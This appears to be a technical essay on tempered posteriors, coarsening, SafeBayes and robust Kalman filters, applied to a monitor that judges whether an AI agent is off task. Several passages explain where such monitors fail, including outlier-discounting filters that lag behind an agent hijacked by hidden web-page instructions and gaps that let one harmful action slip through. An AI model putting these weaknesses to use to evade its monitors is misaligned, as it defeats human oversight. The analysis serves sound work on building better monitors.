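When a monitor's observation model is wrong, every action adds a new error to its belief. One precaution is to give every action less weight. Statisticians do this by raising the likelihood to an exponent $\eta$, usually between 0 and 1, before they apply Bayes' rule. They call the result a *power posterior*, or a tempered or fractional posterior. If $b_0(h)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, the belief after $n$ actions is

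$$b_n(h)\;\propto\;b_0(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\ell_h(o_i)^{\eta}.$$

An exponent of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and an exponent of 0 leaves the belief at the prior. With two hypotheses and a fixed goal,

$$\text{log-odds}=\text{prior log-odds}+\eta\times(\text{sum of log-likelihood ratios}).$$

Discounting reduces the weight of the evidence but not of the prior. In the two-label example, with an exponent of 0.5, an unusual action adds 0.35 nats towards off task instead of 0.69, and an ordinary action subtracts 0.28 instead of 0.56. Discounting multiplies all the evidence by the same positive number, so it never changes which hypothesis the total evidence favours.

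### Bayes' rule as a trade-off

The exponent looks like an arbitrary fix, but it fits into an alternative derivation of Bayes' rule. Take every belief $q$ that a monitor could hold after an observation $o$, and give each one a cost with two parts. The first is the average of $-\log\ell_h(o)$ over the hypotheses, weighted by $q$ and multiplied by $\eta$. It is high if $q$ favours hypotheses that made the observation improbable. The second is the KL divergence of $q$ from the prior, which penalises large changes of mind:

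$$J(q)=\eta\sum_h q(h)\,[-\log\ell_h(o)]+\sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)}{b_0(h)}.$$

Both parts are averages over $q$, so they combine into one logarithm. Write $b$ for the power posterior and $Z$ for the total that normalises it, $Z=\sum_h b_0(h)\,\ell_h(o)^{\eta}$. Then

$$J(q)=\sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)}{b_0(h)\,\ell_h(o)^{\eta}}=D(q\,\|\,b)-\log Z.$$

The term $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals the power posterior $b$, so $b$ minimizes the objective. With $\eta=1$, $b$ is the ordinary posterior. Starting from even odds, one unusual action raises the optimal belief in "off task" to 67% at full weight ($\eta=1$) and 59% at half weight ($\eta=1/2$).

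This derivation doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, used it to justify updating beliefs when the model is wrong or when there is no model at all. The loss can be any function that scores a hypothesis against an observation, such as the distance between a proposed median and the observation when estimating a median. Their central requirement is coherence, which means that updating on two observations together must give the same belief as updating on one and then the other. They proved that, within a broad family of penalties for moving away from the prior, only the KL divergence satisfies this requirement.

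The framework does not set the scale of the loss. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which hypothesis minimises it on average, but it changes how far each observation moves the belief. Jewson notes that a likelihood has a natural scale because probabilities must sum to one, while a general loss has no such constraint. Wu and Martin describe an argument that a wrong likelihood also lacks a natural scale if it is used only to score hypotheses, so someone has to choose the scale by setting the exponent.

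McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that only some results of this procedure should be called beliefs. They reserve "belief posterior" for the result of conditioning on data in a probability model, and show that a loss-based update qualifies only if the loss is the negative logarithm of some likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. They call any other result a "decision posterior", a rule for spreading weight over options that balances fit against departure from a default. An operator who reads a decision posterior of 90% as a 90% chance that the agent is off task needs evidence from past runs that these percentages match how often the agent was off task. McAlinn and Takanashi also warn against using the normalising total $Z$ to compare models when the result is not a belief posterior, because adding a data-only term to the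 loss changes $Z$ but not the posterior.

### What a fixed exponent repairs

If every action appears $k$ times in the log, discounting the evidence with an exponent of $1/k$ exactly cancels the copies. For the log that recorded each of 100 actions four times, an exponent of 1/4 raises the coverage of the monitor's 95% interval from 67% to 95%.

Uneven copying is harder to correct for. If the on-task agent automatically retries every failed command twice, an unusual action counts three times and an ordinary one once. An exponent of 1/3 gives each unusual action the right total weight but cuts ordinary actions to a third of their proper weight. The log-odds still drift towards off task, by 0.08 nats per distinct action instead of 0.23. After 25 distinct actions, the typical odds are 7 to 1 that the agent is off task, instead of 330 to 1, so the monitor is less confident but still wrong. The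 correct repair is to discount only the retries, which requires the monitor to recognise them.

For the honest agent with a 50% rate of unusual actions, the actions are independent but the monitor's frequencies are wrong. An exponent of 0.5 halves the drift towards "off task", from 0.067 to 0.033 nats per action. After 100 actions, the typical odds are 28 to 1 instead of 790 to 1, and the share of runs in which the monitor's belief in "off task" exceeds 99% falls from 62% to 31%. But a fixed exponent only delays the false certainty, in proportion to the discount. The typical odds still reach 790 to 1, after 200 actions instead of 100, and about 630,000 to 1 after 400, when 91% of runs are above 99%.

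The reason is easier to see from an equivalent model. In the two-label example, an exponent of 0.5 gives exactly the belief of an undiscounted monitor that expects 37% unusual actions from on-task agents and 52% from off-task ones. Those frequencies produce likelihood ratios that are the square roots of the original ones. Discounting by half therefore amounts to assuming that the two kinds of agent behave more alike. The honest agent's rate of 50% is still closer to the off-task figure. (This equivalence also makes the discounted belief a belief posterior in McAlinn and Takanashi's sense. With three hypotheses and two labels, there are generally no frequencies that do the same job.)

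### An exponent that shrinks as the run grows

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, derive an exponent differently. They assume that the model correctly describes some idealised data and that the monitor observes a slightly corrupted version of it. Ordinary Bayes conditions on the idealised data being identical to the observed data, whereas they condition on the two being close, as measured by the KL divergence between their frequencies. Since the size of the corruption is unknown, they give the allowed distance an exponential distribution with mean $1/a$, where the user chooses $a$.

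For data with finitely many possible values, such as labels, they showed that the resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately a power posterior with exponent

$$\eta_n=\frac{a}{a+n}.$$

The derivation rests on adding two sources of uncertainty. With $n$ observations, sampling error contributes a variance of order $1/n$ and corruption contributes one of order $1/a$. The data are therefore worth about as much as

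$$n\,\eta_n=\frac{1}{1/n+1/a}$$

clean observations. For short runs this is close to $n$, and for long runs it approaches $a$ and never exceeds it. The belief stops sharpening, which Miller and Dunson consider appropriate, because more corrupted data cannot remove the uncertainty about the corruption.

Their simplest illustration tests whether a coin is fair when recording errors make it appear to land heads 51% of the time. They set $a=1{,}250$ to tolerate errors of about two percentage points. With enough tosses, the standard posterior rejects the fair coin with near certainty, while the coarsened posterior's probability that the coin is fair levels off at about 96% by their formula. The coarsened posterior does reject the fair coin if the recorded rate is 56%, which is well outside the tolerance. In another simulation, the data came from two lopsided clusters, but the model assumed symmetrical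 ones. The standard posterior added more and more clusters as the data grew, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. A monitor that learned its own list of agent behaviours could likewise add new kinds of agent to account for small misfits.

For the monitor with two labels, suppose $a=20$. That corresponds to an expected divergence of 1/20, or 0.05 nats, about the distance between an honest agent with a 45% rate of unusual actions and the 30% that the model predicts. For the agent with a 50% rate, the log-odds now approach 20 × 0.067, or 1.34 nats. Starting from even odds, this gives:

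| Exponent | Honest agent with a 50% rate, after 100 actions | Same agent, in an endless run | Off-task agent with a 60% rate, after 100 actions | Same agent, in an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 to 1 | no limit | 220 million to 1 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 28 to 1 | no limit | 15,000 to 1 | no limit |
| 20/(20 + n) | 3.0 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 47 to 1 |

All the figures are typical odds that the agent is off task. Coarsening keeps the false accusation below about 79%, however long the run.

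The same limit applies to true accusations. If off-task agents are rare, so that the monitor starts from one in 1,000, evidence worth 47 to 1 raises its belief that the agent is off task only to about 4.5%, and a longer run won't raise it further. The fixed exponent of 0.5 has no such limit. It only doubles the number of off-task actions the monitor needs to reach even odds, from 36 to about 72. Miller and Dunson acknowledge more generally that a coarsened posterior is less concentrated than it should be when the model is better than the user feared.

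Raising $a$ makes detection possible again. With $a=60$ and the same prior, the belief for an off-task agent passes even odds after about 90 actions and approaches 99% in the long run, while the belief for the honest agent with a 50% rate levels off at about 5%. The margin is thin, though, since an honest agent with a rate above 54% would eventually pass even odds too. Together, $a$ and the prior set a threshold on the agent's long-run rate of unusual actions. With a prior of one in 1,000, the threshold is 54% for $a=60$ and 72% for $a=20$. Under a fixed exponent it stays at 44.7%, whatever the prior. An operator could measure how much the rate varies across runs known to be honest and set the threshold above most of those rates. No choice of $a$ would help with honest agents whose rate matches that of off-task ones.

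Coarsening also gives up the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues required. As the run gets longer, the exponent falls for every action, including those the monitor has already processed, so the monitor cannot use its last belief as its next prior. If it treated 100 actions as 100 separate batches of one, it would apply an exponent of 20/21 each time and give them the weight of 95 actions instead of 17. For a fixed goal, the monitor can easily avoid this by storing the undiscounted sum and the number of actions, and applying the exponent at the end.

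### Choosing the exponent from the data

Coarsening requires the user to specify how wrong the model might be. Several other methods use the data to choose an exponent. The obvious Bayesian approach, choosing the exponent whose predictions gave the data the highest probability, doesn't work well. Grünwald and van Ommen found that in their regression problem it tends to choose values near 1, which give nearly the standard posterior, and that posterior predicts badly there.

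Their alternative, SafeBayes, changes one step. It tries a list of exponents, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each exponent, it goes through the data in order, computing the power posterior from the earlier observations and using the next observation to score each hypothesis separately. A hypothesis's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that observation. SafeBayes averages the scores, weighted by the power posterior, and chooses the exponent whose averages have the lowest total across the data.

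The standard method averages the hypotheses' predictions and then takes the logarithm, whereas SafeBayes scores each hypothesis separately and averages the scores. Suppose two hypotheses have equal belief, and one gave the next observation a probability of 10% and the other 90%. The averaged prediction is 50%, which has a log loss of 0.69. Scored separately, the hypotheses have losses of 2.30 and 0.11, which average 1.20. The two methods agree when the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses that make similar predictions. They diverge under hypercompression, when a mixture predicts well although its members do not, and SafeBayes penalises this. In the regression experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4, which repaired the fit.

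SafeBayes does not help the monitor with two hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that it chooses an exponent far below 1 only if the standard posterior fails to concentrate, but this monitor's posterior concentrates on the wrong answer. For the honest agent with a 50% rate, "off task" predicts the labels slightly better than "on task", with an average score of 0.714 against 0.780 (lower is better). The total score is lowest when belief moves to "off task" as fast as possible, so on average SafeBayes would choose an exponent of 1.

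Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods. Holmes and Walker's method sets the exponent so that the expected change from prior to posterior on the real data equals the change an ordinary Bayesian would expect if the model were right. Lyddon and colleagues' method uses a bootstrap, which reweights the data at random many times, refits the model each time and records how much the estimate varies. It then sets the exponent so that the posterior's spread matches that variation. Syring and Martin's method targets coverage directly. It draws new samples from the observed data, computes a 95% credible region from each, and adjusts the exponent until about 95% of the regions contain the original estimate.

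The comparison used simulated data, so Wu and Martin knew the right answers. In one set of simulations, they fitted a linear regression that assumed equal noise everywhere to data whose noise depended on a predictor. In another, they used a logistic regression of the wrong shape to estimate a medical threshold, the improvement above which patients tend to feel that a treatment has worked. The table gives the actual coverage of nominal 95% regions under the most severe misspecification in each set:

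| Method | Linear, 100 points | Linear, 400 points | Logistic, 100 points | Logistic, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Information matching | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Bootstrap | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

In the linear case, calibrating for coverage worked, with an average exponent of about 0.54. The bootstrap method did worst because its exponent averaged 2.45 for the smaller samples, which gave the data more weight instead of less. When the misspecification was mild or the noise was heavy-tailed, the methods mostly did well, although the bootstrap method still fell short in small samples.

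In the logistic case all four methods failed, and more data made them worse. With coverage calibration, the average interval shrank from 1.41 to 0.69 as the sample grew from 100 to 400, but the typical error of the estimate fell only from 0.59 to 0.50, so the intervals were narrowing around the wrong value. An exponent mainly controls the width of the posterior and has little effect on its centre. The monitor has the same problem when its closest hypothesis is the false one.

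Changing the loss did help. Wu and Martin dropped the logistic model and scored each possible threshold by how many patients it misclassified. With this loss and coverage calibration, the intervals contained the true threshold in about 96% of the severe cases. SafeBayes chose exponents that were too large, and its coverage fell from 80% to 62% as the samples grew. The new loss worked because it directly measured how well a threshold classified patients, but it required every patient's report of whether the treatment had helped. A monitor watching a live run has no equivalent report of the agent's goal.

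### One exponent for several parameters

Even when the posterior is centred in the right place, a single exponent may not correct its variance. With a large sample, a fixed exponent $\eta$ changes the posterior variance to $V^{-1}/(\eta n)$, but the estimate's actual variance is still $V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}/n$, as given by the sandwich formula. For a single parameter, the two are equal if $\eta=V/\Lambda$. For several parameters, $V$ and $\Lambda$ are matrices, and a single exponent can make the variances equal only if $\Lambda$ is a scalar multiple of $V$.

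Suppose a monitor estimates two separate rates, how often an agent's commands look unusual and how often its file edits do. The log has 400 entries of each kind, but the commands are 100 distinct ones, each recorded four times, while the edits are all distinct. The correct exponent is therefore 1/4 for the commands and 1 for the edits. If both true rates are 50%, using 1/2 for both as a compromise gives 95% intervals that contain the true rate 83% of the time for commands and 99% for edits, so the intervals are too narrow for commands and too wide for edits. Jewson describes methods that avoid this by adjusting the curvature of the log-likelihood in each direction, or by replacing the log-likelihood with a quadratic expression built from its slope. Both are designed to match the sandwich formula for all parameters at once.

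### Better beliefs and better predictions need different exponents

Discounting the evidence by a fixed exponent does little to improve the monitor's forecasts of what the agent will do next once the sample is moderately large. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that the choice of exponent then makes almost no difference to predictions. Their main condition is that the posterior concentrates. Every exponent in a fixed positive range then leads to the same point, so the predictions become nearly identical whether or not the model is right. In simulations with a normal distribution, varying the exponent between 0.01 and 100 changed predictive accuracy very little over most of that range. Small samples are an exception, and in a coin-tossing experiment the exponent still mattered after 100 tosses.

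The two-label monitor behaves the same way. After 100 actions by the honest agent whose actions are unusual 50% of the time, it typically predicts a 60% chance that the next action will be unusual if the evidence gets full weight, and 59% if it gets half weight. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering cannot restore calibrated predictions under a wrong model, because even the best member of the model is not calibrated. Their conclusion does not cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate. With coarsening at $a=20$, the monitor keeps some belief in both hypotheses, so its prediction levels off at 54%, closer to the true 50%.

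To improve predictions in a long run, an exponent has to shrink roughly as fast as $1/n$, which may leave the belief about the parameter too uncertain. Thomas and Corander (2019), in *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, give an extreme case in which the model assumed a standard deviation of 0.1 for data whose real standard deviation was about 3. With 1,000 observations, the exponent that gave the best predictions was about one in a million. It worked by leaving the mean uncertain by about 3 units, which made up for the noise the model left out. The data determine the mean to within about 0.1, and a credible interval of that width would need an exponent of about 0.001, a thousand times larger.

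Thomas and Corander then trained a classifier to distinguish the observed data from data simulated by the tempered model. It found no significant difference when the observed data were Gaussian, but when they had the heavier tails of a Laplace distribution, it detected the misfit even at the best exponent. This check is useful after choosing an exponent, because choosing the best available value doesn't reveal whether all of them are bad.

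*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) analyzes exponents chosen from the data, whereas earlier theory mostly treated the exponent as a constant. The exponent can shrink as the sample grows. If it shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, the effective number of observations grows without limit, and under regularity conditions the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate. For the posterior mean to be as accurate as that estimate in large samples, the exponent must shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 observations, these two thresholds correspond roughly to exponents of 0.0001 and 0.01. Coarsening does not meet the first condition, by design, because its effective number of observations levels off at $a$.

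Their experiments show that common methods can choose exponents on the wrong side of these thresholds. They simulated regressions in which the model either included or omitted an important variable. When the model omitted it, cross-validation that scores predictive probabilities chose exponents that shrank at about the rate $1/n$, so the guarantee of a normal posterior did not apply. When the model was correct, the same method chose an effectively infinite exponent in about half of the larger samples. SafeBayes's exponents settled near a constant in both cases. On wage data for about 28,000 American men, SafeBayes chose values close to 1, while cross-validation chose infinity for all three models tested.

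An infinite exponent puts all the belief on whichever hypothesis fits best, so a monitor with two hypotheses would reach certainty after a single action. Any automatic choice of exponent therefore needs an upper limit, and 1 is the natural limit if the purpose is caution. The thresholds apply to estimates of continuous parameters and don't protect a monitor whose two hypotheses are both wrong.

### Discounting inside a filter

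When the hidden state can change, the monitor can apply the exponent to the likelihood in the correction step and leave the prediction step unchanged. This gives the transition model more influence relative to the observations. In the two-label example, suppose the monitor assumes a 2% chance of switching in either direction. With an exponent of 0.5, an unbroken series of unusual actions can raise the belief in "off task" to at most 95%, instead of 98%. The exponent also slows the response to a real change. If the agent goes off task when the belief in "on task" is at its maximum, that belief takes about 17 actions of average evidence to fall to even odds, instead of 11. The delay less than doubles because the discounted belief starts from a lower maximum. If the assumed switching probability is wrong, the observations also do less to correct the resulting error.

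Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, uses a filter of this kind for cases in which nobody can write down a likelihood, for instance because the evidence consists of documents, emails and tool outputs. A language model reads the evidence and returns a probability for each hidden state. Dixon puts this vector, $q_t$, in the place of the likelihood:

$$b_t(s)\;\propto\;q_t(s)^{\eta}\,\bar b_t(s).$$

Dixon shows that this update solves the same trade-off as before, with the predicted belief as the prior and $-\log q_t(s)$ as the loss. If the exponent is 0, the filter uses only the transition model, not the language model. Values between 0 and 1 are meant to allow for overconfidence in the language model's answers.

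The exponent does not correct the error of using the language model's answer as a likelihood. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence given each state, whereas the language model gives the probability of each state given the evidence. Its answer already includes some prior, and the filter then multiplies it by another. Suppose a language model judges an uninformative action and returns 95% for "on task" because most agents are on task. The filter treats this as evidence of 19 to 1. With a fixed goal and an exponent of 0.5, ten such uninformative actions would together count as evidence of about 2.5 million to 1 for "on task". Dividing each answer by the language model's base rate before applying the exponent would remove this effect, if the operator can estimate that base rate. If successive prompts share much of their content, the filter will also count the shared evidence repeatedly.

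Dixon's case study applies the filter to the American stock market, using daily prices for five large companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index from 2021 to 2025. The four hidden states are "Risk-on", "Neutral", "Risk-off" and "Crisis", and the filter starts with equal belief in each. Belief in "Neutral" averaged 75%, and "Neutral" was the most probable state 84% of the time. Belief in "Risk-off" and "Crisis" rose during the uncertainty over American tariffs in March and April 2025, and belief in "Crisis" rose again in June, during the fighting between Israel and Iran. A simulated portfolio that bought or sold the index fund according to these beliefs returned 4.4% a year.

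These results show that the filter can turn a language model's answers into fairly steady beliefs that move at plausible times. They do not show whether discounting helps, because Dixon gives no value for the exponent and no comparison with an undiscounted filter. The paper defines a Brier score but does not report one, so it does not measure whether the beliefs matched later events. Matching peaks to known crises after the fact is weak evidence, especially if the language model's training data covered those crises.

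Dixon suggests that a later version could put a prior on the exponent and average over it. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. In a regression model where the exponent was equivalent to a standard tuning parameter, choosing it by Bayesian methods discounted the data far too little when the model was wrong. A wrong model can make a large exponent look well supported, so the choice needs a check from outside the model, such as past runs where the operator knows what the agent was doing.

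## How do robust filters change the update?

A fixed exponent discounts routine and bizarre observations by the same amount. Some robust filters instead give bizarre observations less weight, while others make the estimate less certain after one. Engineers developed most of these filters to track continuous quantities, such as an aircraft's position. They are easiest to understand in that setting, so this section starts there before turning to a monitor with a few hypotheses.

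### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter applies the usual predict and correct steps to a hidden state that is a number, or a list of numbers. It assumes that the dynamics are linear and all noise is Gaussian. The belief is then Gaussian too, so a mean and a variance describe it completely. Suppose a monitor tracks how far an agent's behaviour has drifted from normal, and each reading $y$ equals the true drift plus noise. Write $m$ and $P$ for the predicted mean and variance, and $R$ for the variance of the noise. The correction step is

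$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad m_{\text{new}}=m+K\,(y-m),\qquad P_{\text{new}}=(1-K)\,P.$$

The *gain* $K$ is the fraction of the gap between prediction and reading that the filter closes. If the predicted mean is 0 and both variances are 1, the gain is one half. A reading of 10 therefore moves the mean to 5 and reduces the variance to 0.5.

A reading of 0 would also reduce the variance to 0.5, because the formula for the variance does not include $y$. But under the model, readings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so a reading of 10 is about seven standard deviations from the mean, and readings that extreme should occur less than twice in a trillion. The filter still becomes as confident as it would after a routine reading. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) notes that this follows from assuming that the model is correct.

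If the reading was a glitch, the true drift is probably still near 0, and if the agent really changed, it is probably near 10. The new 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 6.4, which excludes both values.

### Weighting observations by surprise

One repair is to choose a separate exponent for each observation. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, call their version the weighted observation likelihood filter, or WoLF. It multiplies the log-likelihood of each reading by a squared weight that falls as the reading moves away from its prediction:

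$$W^2=\frac{1}{1+(y-m)^2/c^2}.$$

The user chooses $c$, which sets how large a gap must be before the discount becomes severe. For a Gaussian model, multiplying the log-likelihood by $W^2$ is the same as dividing the noise variance by $W^2$, so the rest of the Kalman filter stays the same.

With $c=1$, a reading of 10 gets a squared weight of 1/101, which raises the noise variance from 1 to 101. The gain falls to 1/102, so the mean moves only to 0.10 and the variance falls only to 0.99. The filter also discounts routine readings, but less. A reading of 1 moves the mean to 0.33, compared with 0.5 under the Kalman filter.

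Duran-Martin and colleagues proved that corrupting one reading can change this filter's beliefs by only a limited amount, measured by the KL divergence between the beliefs that the corrupted and the original readings produce. In the example, replacing a reading of 0 with 10 causes a divergence of 25 nats in the Kalman filter, and replacing it with 20 causes 100. For the weighted filter with $c=1$, the divergence never exceeds about 0.19 nats, however extreme the corrupted reading.

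Duran-Martin and colleagues also tested a stricter version that ignores a reading completely if it lies beyond a threshold. In 500 simulations of tracking an object in two dimensions, they corrupted the readings either with heavy-tailed noise or by doubling the expected reading 5% of the time. Both versions followed the object well and ran about as fast as the ordinary Kalman filter. One older robust filter coped only with the doubled readings, and another coped with neither kind of corruption. The comparison depended on choosing $c$ to minimise the tracking error in the first simulation, where they knew the object's true position. An agent monitor may not be able to tune $c$ this way.

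The method assumes the errors are in the readings. Duran-Martin and colleagues list sudden jumps in the hidden state among the problems it does not handle, and they also assume the user knows the noise variances.

### Replacing the log-likelihood

Under Bayes' rule, a single observation that a hypothesis considers nearly impossible can eliminate it. Boustati, Damoulas and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Bayesian Filtering via Sequential Monte Carlo*, replaced the log-likelihood with a score based on the β-divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions that is less sensitive to outliers. For observations with finitely many values, the score of hypothesis $h$ is

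$$\frac{\ell_h(o)^{\beta}}{\beta}-\frac{1}{1+\beta}\sum_{o'}\ell_h(o')^{1+\beta}.$$

For continuous readings, an integral replaces the sum. The first term cannot fall below zero, so an "impossible" observation can lower a hypothesis's weight by only a limited amount. The second term does not depend on the observation. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the belief approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. With $\beta=0.1$, the reading of 10 moves the mean to about 0.09 and the variance to about 1.08, much as in the weighted filter.

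The new belief is no longer exactly Gaussian, so Boustati and colleagues used a particle filter, which represents the belief with many sampled states. In a simulated tracking problem where the normal noise had a standard deviation of 1, they corrupted 10% of the readings with noise of standard deviation 100. Over a wide range of $\beta$, their filter's median error was about a tenth of an ordinary particle filter's and a hundredth of a Kalman filter's. For $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2, its 90% intervals contained the true state almost 90% of the time.

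The gain was smaller on real data from an air-pollution sensor in London. The error fell from 0.144 with Kalman-based smoothing to 0.059 with $\beta=0.2$, but coverage of the 90% intervals rose from 69% to only about 80%. Boustati and colleagues did not know the true pollution level, so they used the median of the wider sensor network instead.

Reimann and Reich (2026), in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, used score matching, which compares the slopes of log-densities rather than the densities themselves. For a Gaussian model this gives a simple rule. Let $z^2=(y-m)^2/(P+R)$ be the squared surprise, in units of the variance the model expected. The filter replaces the noise variance by

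$$\frac{R}{2}\left(1+\frac{z^2}{q^2}\right)$$

and slightly shifts the reading. With the default $q^2=1$ for a single reading, the reading of 10 has $z^2=50$, so the noise variance becomes 25.5. The mean moves to 0.38 and the variance to 0.96.

A reading that exactly matches its prediction has the opposite effect. The noise variance halves, so the filter gives the reading more weight than the Kalman filter would, and the belief's variance falls to 0.33 instead of 0.5. Reimann and Reich showed that when the model is right and there is one reading per step, the filter counts each reading about 1.31 times on average. The excess disappears as the number of simultaneous readings grows.

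They compared the filters over many rates and sizes of corruption, measuring how often 90% intervals contained the true state:

| Test | Ordinary filter | Score matching | WoLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional tracking, no corruption | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| Two-dimensional tracking, median over all settings | 64% | 86% | 92% |
| 40-variable weather model, no corruption | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| 40-variable weather model, median over all settings | 12% | 91% | 98% |

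The weather test used ensemble filters, which estimate the mean and variance from a small set of simulated states. Both robust methods performed well, but the filters used the correct model of how the hidden state evolved, and only their model of the noise in the readings was wrong.

### Inflating, forgetting and planning for the worst

Other robust filters allow for errors in the transition model. *Variance inflation* multiplies the predicted variance by a factor above one, or adds a constant to it, before the correction step. If the monitor inflates the variance from 1 to 4, the gain rises to 0.8, so the reading of 10 moves the mean to 8 and leaves a variance of 0.8. Inflation makes the filter respond faster to both real changes and glitches.

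*Forgetting* reduces the weight of old observations, on the assumption that the state may have changed since. To estimate a state $x$ at time $t$, the filter maximises

$$\sum_{i\le t}\lambda^{\,t-i}\log \ell_x(o_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is slightly below one. The weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so a forgetting factor of 0.95 gives the filter a memory of about 20 observations. Unlike a fixed exponent, forgetting leaves the newest observation at full weight. Shen and colleagues point out that methods of this general kind usually require the user to know in advance how the transition model might be wrong, or to tune additional settings.

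Worst-case filters dispense with some or all of the assumed probabilities. An *H-infinity* filter makes no assumption about how the noise is distributed. Its objective is to limit the total estimation error relative to the total disturbance, whatever the disturbance is:

$$\frac{\sum_t (x_t-\hat x_t)^2}{(x_0-\hat x_0)^2/P_0+\sum_t w_t^2/Q+\sum_t v_t^2/R}\le\gamma^2.$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the estimate, $w_t$ is the disturbance to the state and $v_t$ is the error in the reading. The constants $P_0$, $Q$ and $R$ now express how much each kind of disturbance matters, and the designer makes $\gamma$ as small as possible. As $\gamma$ increases, the filter approaches the Kalman filter.

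A *distributionally robust* filter keeps a probability model $F_0$ but does not fully trust it. It considers every distribution $F$ within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the model and minimises the largest expected error:

$$\min_{\hat x}\;\max_{F:\,d(F,F_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_F\big[(x-\hat x(y))^2\big].$$

These guarantees are useful when the model is always slightly wrong, but they give little protection against an outlier. In the standard linear versions of both filters, the gain does not depend on the current reading, so a surprise of 100 moves the estimate ten times as far as a surprise of 10. This is consistent with the H-infinity guarantee, which allows a larger error when the disturbance is larger.

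### Is a surprise noise or the start of a change?

A filter that discounts surprising observations will also discount the first signs of a real change. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and adopts a new goal. The monitor's predictions are still based on the old behaviour, so the agent's next actions will look like outliers and the filter will give them little weight.

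The cost is visible if the readings in the running example stay at 10. Suppose each prediction step adds 0.5 to the variance, which keeps the Kalman filter's predicted variance at 1. With the same settings as before, the filters respond as follows:

| Filter | Error if the first 10 is a glitch | Estimate after four readings of 10 | Readings of 10 needed to reach 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4 |
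| Score matching | 0.38 | 3.5 | 8 |
| WoLF | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18 |
| WoLF with a threshold | 0 | 0 | never |

The error column assumes that the true drift is still 0. The threshold version never moves because each rejection keeps its prediction at 0, so it rejects the next reading for being too far away. Increasing $c$ makes the smoothly weighted filter respond faster but also makes it more vulnerable to glitches. With $c=5$, a single false reading moves the estimate by 1.7.

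Shen and colleagues found the same failure in a simulation of a 60-variable weather model whose dynamics occasionally switched without any signal to the filter. Two filters that reject outliers did worse than an ordinary filter. After a switch, the correct readings looked like outliers, so these two filters rejected several in a row and their estimates fell further behind the true state. Reimann and Reich write that rejecting observations in chaotic systems is safe only if reliable ones are plentiful.

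A single observation is often not enough to tell a glitch from a real change. A glitch tends to disappear at the next reading, while a real change persists, so a filter could respond to a surprise by widening its belief and using the next few readings to tell which it was. This works less well when an agent can do harm with a single action, such as deleting a database, because the monitor may not get a second reading in time.

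### Predictively oriented filtering

The filter that Shen and colleagues developed widens its belief in this way. They start from the trade-off that yields Bayes' rule and keep its penalty for moving away from the prediction. They change the penalty that a belief $q$ pays for fitting the observation badly, by swapping the logarithm and the average:

$$\text{Bayes: } -\sum_h q(h)\log \ell_h(o)\qquad\qquad\text{predictively oriented: } -\log\sum_h q(h)\,\ell_h(o).$$

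For a continuous state, integrals replace the sums. The Bayesian penalty averages the scores of the individual hypotheses, so over a long run it is lowest when all belief is on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The new penalty scores the averaged prediction instead, and its expected value is a constant plus the KL divergence of that prediction from the truth. If a mixture of hypotheses predicts better than any single one, the new penalty is lowest when belief stays spread out.

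The new penalty favours staying uncertain about the honest agent whose actions are unusual half the time, because a belief of two-thirds in "off task" predicts that rate and certainty would not. If the true rate were 60%, the penalty would favour certainty in "off task". Shen and colleagues say the defining property of predictively oriented posteriors, which earlier work introduced for fixed parameters, is that the belief concentrates on one value if and only if the model is correct.

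Unlike predictively oriented filtering, which is designed to predict well, SafeBayes penalises such mixtures because it is designed to find a good single hypothesis.

Shen and colleagues restrict the belief to Gaussians to make the calculation fast enough for a filter. In the running example, the new variance $P$ is the value that minimises

$$P-\log P+\log(P+1)+\frac{y^2}{P+2},$$

and the new mean is $y/(P+2)$. A reading of 0 gives a variance of 0.62, slightly above the Kalman filter's 0.5. A reading of 10 gives a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 8.07. The filter barely moves its estimate but becomes much less certain of it.

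The wide belief gives the next reading more weight. If the readings stay at 10, the estimate goes from 0.99 to 3.9, 7.7 and 9.3, nearly matching the Kalman filter's by the fourth reading. If the second reading is 0 instead, the estimate falls back to 0.29, while the Kalman filter's is still 2.5. But after a single reading of 10, the 95% interval runs from about −4.6 to 6.6. It includes the old value but not the new one, so even this filter's initial estimate fits a glitch better than a real change.

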